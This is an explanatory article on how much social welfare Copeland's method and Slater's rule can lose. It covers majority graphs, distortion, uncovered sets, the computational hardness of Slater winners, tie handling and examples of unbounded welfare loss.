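# Copeland's method and Slater's rule: how much welfare their winners can lose

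## What is a majority graph, and how is lost welfare measured?

In social choice theory, Copeland's method and Slater's rule are procedures for choosing one winner from voters' rankings of the options. If one option would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, both rules elect it. Both depend only on which option wins each head-to-head vote, not on the size of the majority, so either can elect an option that gives voters far less total welfare than another option would have. How much less depends on what one assumes about the voters.

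In one example, seven voters rank three alternatives, a, b and c, which might be candidates, policies or meeting dates. Three voters rank them abc, meaning a first and c last, two rank them cba, and two rank them bac. The cba and bac voters prefer b to a, so b beats a by 4 to 3. The margin of one alternative over another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, so b's margin over a is 1. Both a and b beat c by 5 to 2, a margin of 3.

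Now put a point on paper for each alternative and draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair: from b to a, from b to c, and from a to c. This is the majority graph of the election. It has an arrow from one alternative to another whenever more voters prefer the first to the second than the reverse, and it does not record by how many. (An exact tie leaves a pair without an arrow. With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, ties cannot happen.)

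In this election, b beats both of its rivals. An alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, after Nicolas de Condorcet, who advocated pairwise majority voting in 1785. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Copeland's method and Slater's rule are both Condorcet-consistent. Plurality is not, because it elects the alternative with the most first places, which here is a, with three to b's two.

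Some elections have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives abc, bca and cab. The first and third voters prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1, which is called a majority cycle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses in its account of Condorcet's paradox, the majority's preferences are cyclic even though every voter's ranking is orderly. Condorcet consistency places no constraint on the outcome of this election, so Condorcet-consistent rules can handle it differently.

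### Every majority graph comes from some election

Larger graphs can contain many overlapping cycles, and even strange ones can arise from voters' rankings. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for any way of drawing arrows between the alternatives, with at most one arrow per pair, some set of rankings has exactly that majority graph.

The proof constructs an election with two voters for each arrow. For an arrow from a to b, one voter ranks a first, b second and the others in any order. The second voter ranks the others first, in the reverse order, then a, then b. The two voters agree that a is better than b and disagree about every other pair, so they add 2 to the margin of a over b and nothing to any other margin. Doing this for every arrow produces the whole graph. For the cycle above, the construction gives the rankings abc and cab for the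 first arrow, bca and abc for the second, and cab and bca for the third, which is the three-voter election with every voter doubled.

With m alternatives and an arrow between every pair, McGarvey's construction needs m(m − 1) voters. Ten alternatives take 90 voters, and each pairwise contest ends 46 to 44. Later results need far fewer voters. In *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues describe Stearns's bound of m + 2 voters and a later bound by Erdős and Moser that grows only like m / log m. Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger (2013), in *Realizing Small Tournaments Through Few Permutations*, checked by computer that three voters suffice for every tie-free majority graph on up to seven alternatives. With eight alternatives there are 6,880 essentially different tie-free graphs, and 96 of them need five voters. No fixed number of voters can produce every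 majority graph, so the number of voters must be allowed to grow.

To show that a rule can choose badly, one can start by drawing an inconvenient majority graph, because the theorem guarantees that some electorate produces it. The theorem does not determine how well off those voters are. Many different sets of rankings share one majority graph, so an argument about welfare has to choose among them carefully.

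### From utilities to distortion

A ranking shows that a voter prefers a to b but not by how much. To measure welfare, we assume that each voter has a utility for each alternative, a non-negative number that measures how much the voter gains if that alternative wins. The social welfare of an alternative is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. If a\* is the alternative with the highest social welfare and w is the one the rule elects, the welfare ratio is the social welfare of a\* divided by that of w. The ratio is 1 when the rule elects a\*, and 2 when the winner gives voters half the welfare that a\* would have.

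Here are two sets of utilities for the same seven voters. Both fit the rankings, since no voter ranks an alternative above one that gives them higher utility.

| Voters | Ranking | Utilities for a, b, c (first case) | Utilities for a, b, c (second case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | abc | 10, 2, 0 | 10, 9, 0 |
| 2 | cba | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | bac | 4, 5, 0 | 4, 5, 0 |
| Social welfare | | 40, 20, 6 | 40, 41, 6 |

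The rankings are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only rankings gives the same result in both, and a Condorcet-consistent rule elects b. In the first case the best alternative is a, and the welfare ratio is 40/20 = 2. In the second case the three abc voters like b almost as much as a, so b is the best alternative and the ratio is 1.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a way to measure this problem in 2006, in work on voting among software agents, which can hold exact utilities and still have to submit a ranking. They called the measure distortion. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, build it up in three steps, which are worth keeping apart. Start with the welfare ratio for one set of utilities. Next, hold the rankings fixed and take the worst ratio over all utilities consistent with them. Finally, take the worst case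 over all possible sets of rankings. If f is the rule, R a set of rankings, C(R) the collection of utilities consistent with R, and sw(x, u) the social welfare of x under utilities u, then

$$\operatorname{dist}(f)=\sup_{R}\;\sup_{u\in C(R)}\;\frac{\operatorname{sw}(a^*,u)}{\operatorname{sw}(w,u)},\qquad w=f(R).$$

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds, or infinity if the ratios grow without limit. The calculation fixes the number of alternatives, m, but lets the number of voters vary, so results usually give distortion as a function of m.

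A rule's distortion depends heavily on C(R). A common choice is to require each voter's utilities to sum to 1, so that all voters have the same total utility. Another ties preferences to distances between voters and alternatives. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) avoids such restrictions and instead lets voters give some weight to the common good when they turn utilities into rankings. The same rule can have a very different distortion under each of these assumptions, so a distortion figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

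Ebadian and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of rankings, when each voter's utilities sum to 1, there is always a worst case in which each voter values her top r alternatives at 1/r each and the rest at zero, where r can differ from voter to voter. This makes the worst utilities easier to find. The result holds because every permitted utility function is a weighted average of functions of this form, and the quantity to maximise (the welfare of a\* minus the distortion times the welfare of w) is linear in each voter's utilities, so a maximum always occurs when every voter's utility function has this form.

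In the seven-voter election, the worst case for electing b occurs when the three abc voters give all their utility to a, the two cba voters give all of theirs to c, and the two bac voters spread theirs evenly. The bac voters rank b first, so they cannot give it less than 1/3. With these utilities, a has a social welfare of 3⅔ and b has ⅔. Their ratio of 5.5 is the highest possible when utilities are consistent with the rankings and each voter's sum to 1. If the rule had elected a instead, the worst possible ratio would have been 4, so on these rankings plurality's choice has a better welfare guarantee than the Condorcet winner does. This election shows that Condorcet consistency and protection against low welfare are separate goals that can conflict, though one example is not enough to rank the rules.

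### What rankings and majority graphs leave out

Some of this loss is unavoidable for any rule that uses only rankings and picks its winner without a lottery. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two alternatives, where half the voters prefer a to b and half prefer b to a. Suppose the rule picks a. If a's supporters are nearly indifferent, with utility of about 1/2 for each alternative, while b's supporters have utility 1 for b and 0 for a, then b has about three times the social welfare of a. If the rule picks b, the same example with a and b swapped gives the same loss.

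The usual objection to asking voters for their utilities is that people find them hard to state. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues cite work in behavioural economics and decision analysis on the burden of stating precise utilities, and argue that most people find it considerably easier to compare and order alternatives.

Copeland's method and Slater's rule are majority-graph rules (also called C1 rules or unweighted tournament rules), meaning that their choice depends only on the majority graph. Voters' rankings already omit the strength of their preferences, and reducing those rankings to arrows also removes the margins.

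An example with 101 voters isolates the damage from the second step. Suppose 50 voters rank the alternatives abc, 50 rank them bca and one ranks them cab. Then a beats b by 51 to 50, b beats c by 100 to 1, and c beats a by 51 to 50. The majority graph is the same cycle that the three voters produced earlier. Each alternative beats one rival and loses to the other, so a majority-graph rule can choose between them only by its way of breaking ties, and it may well elect c. Suppose also that every voter has utility 2 for their first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their third, so that differences in intensity between voters play no part. The social welfare of a is 101, that of b is 150 and that of c is 52, so electing c gives a welfare ratio of about 2.9. The margins would have cast doubt on c, because it loses to b by 100 to 1 and beats a by only one vote.

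The arrows also put little constraint on the margins behind them. Debord proved a counterpart to McGarvey's theorem in 1987, and *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) sets out both results. For any positive whole numbers attached to the arrows, some election has exactly those margins, provided that the numbers are all odd or all even. If any pair is tied, they must all be even. The majority graph therefore doesn't show whether a given victory was a landslide or came down to a single vote.

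### Whether utilities can be added up

Measuring lost welfare this way assumes that one voter's utility can be added to another's, which many economists have denied. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem shaped modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". If Arrow is right, the sum of voters' utilities is meaningless, and so is distortion, which is calculated from it.

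The welfare ratio requires utilities to have a common zero as well as a common unit. If they share a unit but have no natural zero, one may add a constant to a voter's utilities without changing what they mean. Adding 10 to every utility in the first case of the table raises the social welfare of a from 40 to 110 and that of b from 20 to 90. a is still better by 20 points, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2. Of the scales that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, only the most demanding one keeps the ratio fixed. It has a common unit and a common zero, and the only change it allows is multiplying everybody's utilities by the same positive number.

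Boutilier and colleagues accept that standard expected utility theory provides little foundation for comparing different people's utilities, and that the assumptions behind a utilitarian approach do not hold in every setting. But they argue that the assumptions hold at least approximately in many settings, such as electronic commerce and recommender systems, where the aim is to serve a group of users well.

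Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, offers a reply that bears more directly on comparing voting rules. Comparisons between people concern the utilities, so if one evaluates every rule on the same utilities, no rule gains an advantage from those comparisons, even if nobody can measure the utilities accurately. This seems right, and distortion requires even less measurement, since it is calculated over every set of utilities that the assumptions allow, without trying to find the true one. But the reply supports the claim that one rule does worse than another more strongly than it supports any particular number. A distortion of 5, for example, is meaningful only if the utilities have a meaningful zero. And an assumption such as "each voter's utilities sum to 1" is itself a way of comparing people, because it rules out the possibility that one voter has far more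 at stake than another.

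## How do Copeland's method and Slater's rule choose a winner when majorities form a cycle?

Copeland's method and Slater's rule can choose different winners only when an election has no Condorcet winner. Copeland's method elects the alternative with the most pairwise victories. Slater's rule elects the top alternative in the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities.

### Copeland's method

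The Copeland score of an alternative is the number of alternatives it beats by majority, and Copeland's method elects the alternative with the highest score. With m alternatives, scores run from 0 to m − 1. The method amounts to a round-robin tournament in which each match is a majority vote between two alternatives.

If the number of voters is even, a match can end in a draw, and versions of the method differ in how many points a draw earns. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) describes these versions with a parameter α between 0 and 1, where an alternative gets 1 point for a win, α for a draw and 0 for a loss. According to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011), writers have used "Copeland voting" for both α = 1/2 and α = 0, and Ramon Llull proposed the α = 1 version in the thirteenth century.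 Setting α = 1/2 ranks the alternatives by wins minus losses, because wins plus half the draws equals half of (m − 1 + wins − losses).

The value of a draw can change the result. Suppose two voters have the rankings bac and acb. Both prefer a to c, so a beats c, but they disagree about the other two pairs, so b draws with a and with c.

| Value of a draw | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Elected |
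|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |
| 1/2 | 1½ | 1 | ½ | a |
| 1 (Llull) | 2 | 2 | 1 | a and b |

*Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) uses an election with the same scores to show that Llull's version and the half-point version can give different results. The method is still Condorcet-consistent for every value of α, because a Condorcet winner wins all its matches and scores m − 1, while every other alternative loses at least one match and scores at most m − 2. With an odd number of voters and strict rankings, there are no draws, so all the versions give the same scores. The rest of this section assumes that case except where it discusses pairwise ties.

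Llull, a Catalan philosopher and mystic, designed his version for church elections. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, transcribed and translated his earliest text on the subject, the *Artifitium electionis personarum*, which survives in a single manuscript in the Vatican Library. It describes how a chapter should choose a prelate from among its own members. Llull's example has 16 members and therefore 120 pairs. For each pair, the two people leave the hall and the other 14 declare on oath which of them is worthier. A dot goes next to the letter of whoever gets more votes, or next to both letters if the votes are equal, which is a real possibility with 14 voters. The person with the most dots wins. If several people tie for the most dots, the remaining members vote again between them, and if that doesn't settle it, the chapter draws lots.

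The catalogue date for this text is 1274–83, and Hägele and Pukelsheim think that Llull wrote it well before 1283. Some accounts seem to be mistaken in dating Llull's version of the rule to 1299. Drton, Hägele and colleagues (2001) explain in *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings* that the text from 1299 proposes successive elimination, a different rule in which the candidate who wins the last round wins the election. On a three-way cycle, successive elimination elects whichever candidate enters last, since the winner of the first match always loses to the one who sat it out.

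Election scholars ignored Llull until about 1990. By then the rule was named after Arthur Copeland, who had arrived at it independently and presented it in an unpublished seminar paper at the University of Michigan in 1951.

### Slater's rule

Slater's rule, which goes back to Patrick Slater's 1961 work on inconsistent paired comparisons, scores every possible ranking of the alternatives, whereas Copeland's method scores each alternative separately. A ranking's score is the number of arrows it reverses, and it reverses the arrow from a to b if it places b above a. The rankings with the lowest score are the Slater rankings, and the rule elects the alternative at the top. If Slater rankings have different alternatives at the top, those alternatives tie.

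Xia and Zheng (2020), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings*, describe the count as a distance between a ranking and the majority graph, so a Slater ranking comes as close as possible to agreeing with the majorities. Some other definitions are equivalent. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016), for example, maximises the number of arrows that a ranking respects. This also minimises the number it reverses, because the two numbers always add up to m(m − 1)/2.

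In a three-way cycle, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each alternative beats one other, so all three tie with a Copeland score of 1. Of the six possible rankings, abc, bca and cab each reverse one majority, and acb, bac and cba each reverse two. The first three are therefore the Slater rankings, and since each has a different alternative on top, Slater's rule also gives a three-way tie. Both methods need a tie-break to choose a winner, as in the 101-voter election earlier.

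A slightly larger graph separates the alternatives. Let three voters have these rankings, from best to worst:

- w, d1, d2, a\*
- d1, d2, a\*, w
- a\*, w, d1, d2

Then w beats d1 and d2, d1 beats d2, both d1 and d2 beat a\*, and a\* beats w. All three voters place d2 directly below d1, so d1 and d2 are duplicates, and the graph is the three-way cycle with one position filled twice. This breaks the symmetry because w now has two victories instead of one.

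Under Copeland's method, w and d1 tie with a score of 2, and d2 and a\* have 1 each. Whether w wins depends on the tie-break. Slater's rule elects w outright. The ranking w, d1, d2, a\* reverses a single arrow, the one from a\* to w. No other ranking manages with one reversal: w, d1 and a\* form a cycle, so do w, d2 and a\*, and the arrow from a\* to w is the only one that belongs to both. (The labels fit the welfare argument later on, in which a\* is the alternative that the voters would have been better off with.)

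Up to a change of names, this is the only tie-free majority graph on four alternatives in which following the arrows can take you from any alternative to any other. The other three tie-free graphs are a plain ranking, a Condorcet winner above a three-way cycle, and a three-way cycle above an alternative that loses to everything. In the first two, both rules elect the Condorcet winner. In the last, both declare a tie among the three alternatives in the cycle.

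### Both rules make the smallest repair

Both rules can also be understood as reversing arrows in the majority graph until one alternative is the clear winner. Each elects the alternative that requires the fewest reversals, but the rules differ in what the reversals must achieve.

For Copeland's method, a repair must create a Condorcet winner. Making x a Condorcet winner requires reversing every arrow that points at x and no others. With m alternatives, there are m − 1 − s(x) such arrows, where s(x) is the Copeland score of x, so the alternative with the highest score needs the fewest reversals.

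For Slater's rule, a repair must remove every cycle. A tie-free graph without cycles is a ranking. Some alternative in it must be unbeaten, since otherwise following arrows backwards would eventually lead back to an alternative already visited, which would be a cycle. The unbeaten alternative goes first, and repeating the step with the others gives the rest of the ranking. So every repair produces a ranking, and the reversed arrows are exactly those on which the ranking disagrees with the original graph. The smallest repairs therefore produce the Slater rankings.

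Lampis (2022), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, gives each alternative a Slater score, which is the smallest number of reversals that removes every cycle and leaves that alternative on top. The winner is the alternative with the lowest score. This makes it easy to compare the two rules. Any repair that puts x on top must reverse all the arrows pointing at x. After that, it only has to sort out the other alternatives among themselves. If r(x) is the smallest number of reversals that removes every cycle among the alternatives other than x, then

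$$\text{Slater score of } x=\bigl(m-1-s(x)\bigr)+r(x).$$

The term in brackets is what Copeland's method minimises. Slater's rule adds a charge for the disorder that remains among the losers. In the four-alternative graph the calculation goes like this:

| Alternative | Copeland score | Reversals that make it a Condorcet winner | Further reversals among the others | Slater score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
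| w | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| d2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| a\* | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both w and d1 are one reversal away from being a Condorcet winner. But Slater's rule also counts the reversals needed to put the remaining alternatives in order. Removing w leaves the other three already in order, while removing d1 leaves w, d2 and a\* in a cycle, so Slater's rule prefers w. Counting these extra reversals also places a\* above d2, although the two have the same Copeland score.

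It is debatable whether cycles among the losers should count against a winner. Counting them makes sense if the majority graph is seen as a distorted picture of some true ranking, because every arrow is then evidence about that ranking. But if the goal is only to choose a winner that loses few pairwise votes, it is hard to see why those cycles should matter.

To see why Slater's rule is Condorcet-consistent, suppose that c is a Condorcet winner and that some ranking places k ≥ 1 alternatives above it. Moving c to the top and keeping the others in order changes only the pairs between c and those k alternatives. The old ranking reversed all k of those arrows and the new one reverses none, so the number of reversed arrows falls by k. A ranking without c on top therefore can't be a Slater ranking.

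A winner under either rule beats at least half of its rivals. For Slater's rule, suppose we move x, the top alternative in a Slater ranking, to the bottom. The new ranking reverses all the arrows from x to the alternatives it beats, but no longer reverses the arrows that point at x. The original ranking already reversed as few arrows as possible, so the move can't reduce the number of reversed arrows, and x must win at least as many matches as it loses. For Copeland's method, the average score is (m − 1)/2, and the winner's score can't be below the average.

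### Why both winners are uncovered

Beating half the field is a fairly weak guarantee, since another alternative may still be better in every respect shown in the majority graph. An alternative x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains the alternatives that nothing covers.

*Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* requires only that x beat everything that y beats. The two definitions agree in a tie-free graph, because this condition implies that x also beats y. If y beat x instead, x would be among the alternatives that y beats and would have to beat itself, which is impossible.

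In the four-alternative graph, d1 covers d2 because d1 beats both d2 and a\*, the only alternative that d2 beats. Nothing covers w, d1 or a\*, so these three make up the uncovered set. The uncovered set can therefore contain alternatives that neither rule elects, such as a\*.

Both rules always elect from the uncovered set. For Copeland's method, this follows from the scores. If x covers y, then x beats y and everything that y beats. The Copeland score of x is therefore at least 1 higher than that of y, so y is not a Copeland winner.

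For Slater's rule, suppose that a ranking has y on top and that x covers y. Swapping x and y saves one reversal, because the old ranking reverses the arrow from x to y and the new one does not. Alternatives that were below x stay below both x and y, so nothing changes for them. For any alternative z between y and x, the old ranking places y above z and z above x, while the new one places x above z and z above y.

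| How z fares against x and y | Reversed arrows involving z and x or y, before | The same, after |
|---|---|---|
| Loses to both | 1 | 1 |
| Loses to x, beats y | 2 | 0 |
| Beats both | 1 | 1 |

The table has no row for an alternative that beats x and loses to y, because x beats everything y beats. The count for z never goes up, so the swap reduces the total by at least 1. The ranking with y on top therefore had more reversals than necessary, and y can't be at the top of any Slater ranking.

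An uncovered alternative beats every other alternative either directly or through one intermediate, and this property is easier to use than the definition of the uncovered set. To prove it, suppose y is uncovered and does not beat some other alternative x. There are no ties, so x beats y. Since x doesn't cover y, y beats some alternative z that x does not beat. Then z beats x, so y beats x through z.

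The converse also holds. If x covers y, then neither y nor anything y beats can beat x, so y cannot reach x within two steps. This is why *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) also calls the uncovered alternatives "2-kings". In the four-alternative graph, w beats d1 and d2 directly and reaches a\* through either of them. The covered alternative d2 needs three steps to reach d1, through a\* and then w.

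The two-step property is the main link between these rules and welfare. If w is the elected alternative and a\* is the best one, then either a majority prefers w to a\*, or there is some z such that a majority prefers w to z and a majority prefers z to a\*. A proof of an upper bound can use this fact whatever the rest of the graph looks like. However, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because each of the two majorities may contain barely more than half of the voters, and they may share only one voter.

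Because Copeland and Slater winners are uncovered, both rules elect from within any group of alternatives whose members all beat everything outside it. Any member of such a group covers any outsider, because the outsider beats only other outsiders, and the member beats all of those. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (2015) uses the same fact to prove a result about knockout tournaments. If the alternatives are players and the arrows show who would win each match, there is always some draw that a Copeland or Slater winner would win.

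### The cost of finding the winner

Copeland's method requires going through the ballots once to record who wins each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of candidates, then adding up each candidate's wins. Anyone with the pairwise results can check the outcome by hand.

Slater's rule, taken literally, requires checking every ranking, of which there are about 3.6 million with 10 alternatives and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ with 20. Working up from small groups of alternatives takes far less computation. If x is ranked at the top of a group, the fewest possible reversals is the number of group members that beat x plus the fewest reversals for the group without x. The minimum for the group is the smallest of these totals over every choice of x. With 20 alternatives there are about a million groups, which a computer handles easily, but the number of groups doubles with every added alternative.

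Probably no method avoids this kind of growth. Finding a Slater ranking is the same as solving the minimum feedback arc set problem on a tournament. A tournament here is a graph with exactly one arrow between each pair, and a feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. The problem is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of alternatives would also give polynomial-time methods for many other problems, for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Peters (2026) recounts the history of the proof in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. Researchers had long known that the problem is hard on graphs that may leave pairs unconnected when Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked about tournaments in 1992. Alon answered their question in 2006, and Conitzer found a more explicit proof soon afterwards.

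Finding a Slater winner seems to be even harder than the problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a short certificate is enough to confirm a "yes". A certificate that w is a Slater winner could give a ranking with w on top and count its reversals. But it would also have to show that no ranking has fewer, and there is no obvious short way to do that.

Lampis proved that deciding whether a candidate w is a Slater winner is complete for a class called parallel access to NP. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once. A complete problem is as hard as any in the class. For Slater's rule, the questions would be, for each number k, whether some ranking has at most k reversals, and whether some ranking with w on top does. If both answers first become yes at the same k, then w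 is a winner. The result holds even with only seven voters, and it builds on earlier work by Bachmeier and colleagues, who had shown that the problem is NP-hard in that case.

#### From seven voters to three

Two papers from July 2026 bring the number down to three. Both are mainly about Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings, summed over all voters and pairs. Suppose three voters split 2 to 1 on every pair. A ranking that follows the majority on a pair disagrees with one voter, and a ranking that reverses it disagrees with two. The total disagreement is therefore the number of pairs plus the number of reversed arrows. The number of pairs is fixed, so Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule choose the same rankings in such an election.

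Madarasi (2026) uses this in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* to prove that finding a Slater winner is complete for parallel access to NP even with only three voters who split 2 to 1 on every pair. Three is the minimum because with two voters, an arrow exists only where both agree, so every arrow matches both voters' rankings and there are no cycles.

Peters independently proved that finding the best ranking is NP-hard with three voters, which answered a 25-year-old question about Kemeny's rule. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, and Peters simplified it with the help of AI models and had it formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The proof translates a known hard problem, Max Cut, into an election. The goal in Max Cut is to divide the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides.

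For each point, the construction has six large blocks of alternatives, A to F. Each block beats the blocks that come after it in the alphabet, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Of the 720 ways to order the six blocks, only ABCDEF and DAEBFC reverse as few as three of the arrows between them. These two orders represent the two sides of the division on which the point can be placed. Each link adds two single alternatives, which cause fewer reversals when the ends of the link are on different sides. A Slater ranking of the whole graph therefore gives the best division of the network. The problem is hard because there are many small cycles, each can be repaired in two equally good ways, and the choices interact.

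If every majority contains more than two thirds of the voters, there can be no cycle of three alternatives. The three majorities in such a cycle would add up to more than twice the number of voters, but each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows. A tie-free graph with a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three, so under this condition a tie-free graph is a ranking and both rules elect the alternative at the top. Madarasi shows that the threshold is sharp, since the problem is already hard when every majority is exactly two thirds.

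#### How much the hardness matters

These results concern the worst case as the number of alternatives grows. Xia and Zheng point out that Slater's rule is easy to compute for a fixed number of alternatives, so the hardness matters little in an election with five candidates. It matters more in applications such as combining search results, where there are few voters and a great many alternatives.

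Slater rankings are probably still hard to compute when the votes contain a little randomness. Xia and Zheng studied models in which an adversary chooses a probability distribution over rankings for each voter, and each vote is then drawn at random from that voter's distribution. For a large class of these models, they proved that no algorithm computes Slater rankings in polynomial expected time unless RP = NP, which would contradict standard beliefs about computation.

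Akbari, Escobedo and Sefair (2026) note in *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* that tournaments have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a family of methods that come within any chosen percentage of the smallest number of reversals. These methods may be fine for someone who wants a reasonable ranking, but they are less useful for electing a winner, because a ranking with nearly the fewest reversals can have a different alternative on top.

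Slater rankings are also hard to check. Madarasi proved that deciding whether a given ranking is a Slater ranking is coNP-complete, even with three voters, so a losing candidate who doubts the announced ranking may have no quick way to verify it. Distortion doesn't measure how hard a rule is to compute or check. But Copeland's method takes very little computation and anybody can audit it, so Slater's rule would have to protect welfare noticeably better to justify the added difficulty.

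### Slater's rule when pairs tie

Handling a pairwise tie in Copeland's method only requires deciding how many points it is worth. Ties are harder to handle in Slater's rule, because a ranking must place one of the tied alternatives above the other even though neither has a majority over the other.

The conservative extension handles ties for any majority-graph rule. It breaks the ties in every possible way, applies the rule to each resulting graph, and elects every alternative that wins at least once. With q tied pairs there are 2^q graphs, and applying Slater's rule to each one is a separate NP-hard problem. Akbari and colleagues also worry that the extension elects too many alternatives.

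Akbari and colleagues propose allowing ties in the ranking. They represent a tied pair as two arrows, one in each direction. Two alternatives may share a place in the ranking only if their pairwise vote was tied, and a shared place preserves both arrows. Placing one alternative strictly above another removes any arrow that points from the lower to the higher one, so separating a tied pair removes one arrow, as does reversing a majority. The rule uses the ranking that removes the fewest arrows and elects every alternative in first place. Akbari and colleagues prove that this agrees with Slater's rule whenever there are no tied pairs. Applying the rule is still NP-hard, but requires solving only one problem instead of 2^q.

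The difference shows in the two-voter election with rankings bac and acb, where a beats c, and b ties with both. Since a and c cannot share a place, any ranking must separate at least one of the tied pairs. Two rankings remove only one arrow. One places a and b together above c, and the other places a above b and c together. If the top places of both rankings count, the proposal elects a and b, as does Llull's version of Copeland's method.

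The conservative extension has four graphs. In two of them a is a Condorcet winner, and in one b is. In the fourth, b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, so all three alternatives tie in a cycle. The conservative extension therefore elects c too, although both voters prefer a to c. Akbari and colleagues conjecture that their version elects fewer alternatives than the conservative extension in general.

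## Why can the loss be unlimited when little is assumed about utilities?

The welfare loss can be unlimited even in elections with a Condorcet winner, where every version of Copeland's method and Slater's rule elects that candidate. It does not require cycles or pairwise ties, which different versions of the rules may handle differently.

### Unrestricted utilities

Suppose first that a voter's utilities can be any non-negative numbers. Flanigan and colleagues give an example with two alternatives and 100 voters. Fifty voters have utility 1 for a and 0 for b, and the other fifty have utility 0 for a and 100 for b. If the rule elects a, the social welfare is 50, while b would have given 5,000, so the welfare ratio is 100. Replacing 100 with a million raises the ratio to a million without changing any ballots. If the rule elects b instead, giving the high utilities to the supporters of a produces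 the same ratio.

Every deterministic rule, meaning one that always picks the same winner from the same rankings, therefore has infinite distortion. The argument extends to more than two alternatives if we add some that everyone ranks last and values at zero. It also works without a tie. If 51 voters prefer a and 49 prefer b, then a is the Condorcet winner and the ratio is still about 96. Capping the utilities wouldn't limit the distortion, because dividing them all by 100 puts them between 0 and 1 and leaves the ratio unchanged.

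Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, argue that real elections can look like this. Their example is a proposal in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to allow taller buildings with affordable housing. Suppose that 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, who each get utility 100 if the proposal is accepted, and 90% are homeowners, who each get utility 1 if it is rejected. The majority votes to reject it, although accepting it would produce about 11 times as much welfare. The numbers are illustrative, but a minority also has far more at stake than the majority in familiar decisions about things like wheelchair ramps.

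### Unit-sum utilities

One way to exclude such cases is to require each voter's utilities to sum to 1. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, justify this requirement by noting that it puts all voters on the same scale, which they regard as a form of fairness, and makes finite guarantees possible.

With two alternatives, the assumption limits the ratio to at most 3. At least half of the voters prefer the majority winner, and each of them gives it a utility of at least 1/2, so it has at least a quarter of the total utility. The other alternative therefore has at most three quarters.

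With more alternatives, a voter can prefer w to a rival and still assign w almost no utility. The following election has four alternatives and three equal groups of voters. Each group has a different favourite, and all three groups rank c second. The table shows one voter from each group.

| Ranking | Utility for a | Utility for b | Utility for c | Utility for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acbd | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
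| bcad | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| dcab | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Social welfare | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

Only one group prefers a to c, only one prefers b to c, and only one prefers d to c, so c beats each of them by two to one. The others form no cycle, since a beats b and d, and b beats d. As the Condorcet winner, c wins under both Copeland's method and Slater's rule. But any of the other three would give voters 33 times as much welfare.

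If each voter gives c a utility of ε and the rest to their favourite, the ratio is

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{3\varepsilon}.$$

It is 333 when ε is 0.001, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. Gkatzelis and colleagues use the extreme case, where every voter has utility 1 for their favourite and 0 for everything else, so the alternative in second place has zero welfare. They list Copeland's distortion under unit-sum utilities as unbounded, and the election above shows that Slater's is too.

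In the contest between c and a, two voters prefer c by 0.01 each, and one prefers a by 0.98. The two-to-one margins of victory don't show how little the majority cares, and any Condorcet-consistent rule has to elect c whether or not it uses the margins.

The loss can also be unlimited under some rules that are not Condorcet-consistent. With four alternatives, the Borda rule gives 3 points to the first alternative in each ranking, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Here c gets 6 points, a 5, b 4 and d 3, so Borda also elects c. Anshelevich and colleagues credit Procaccia and Rosenschein's 2006 paper with proving that Borda's distortion is unbounded.

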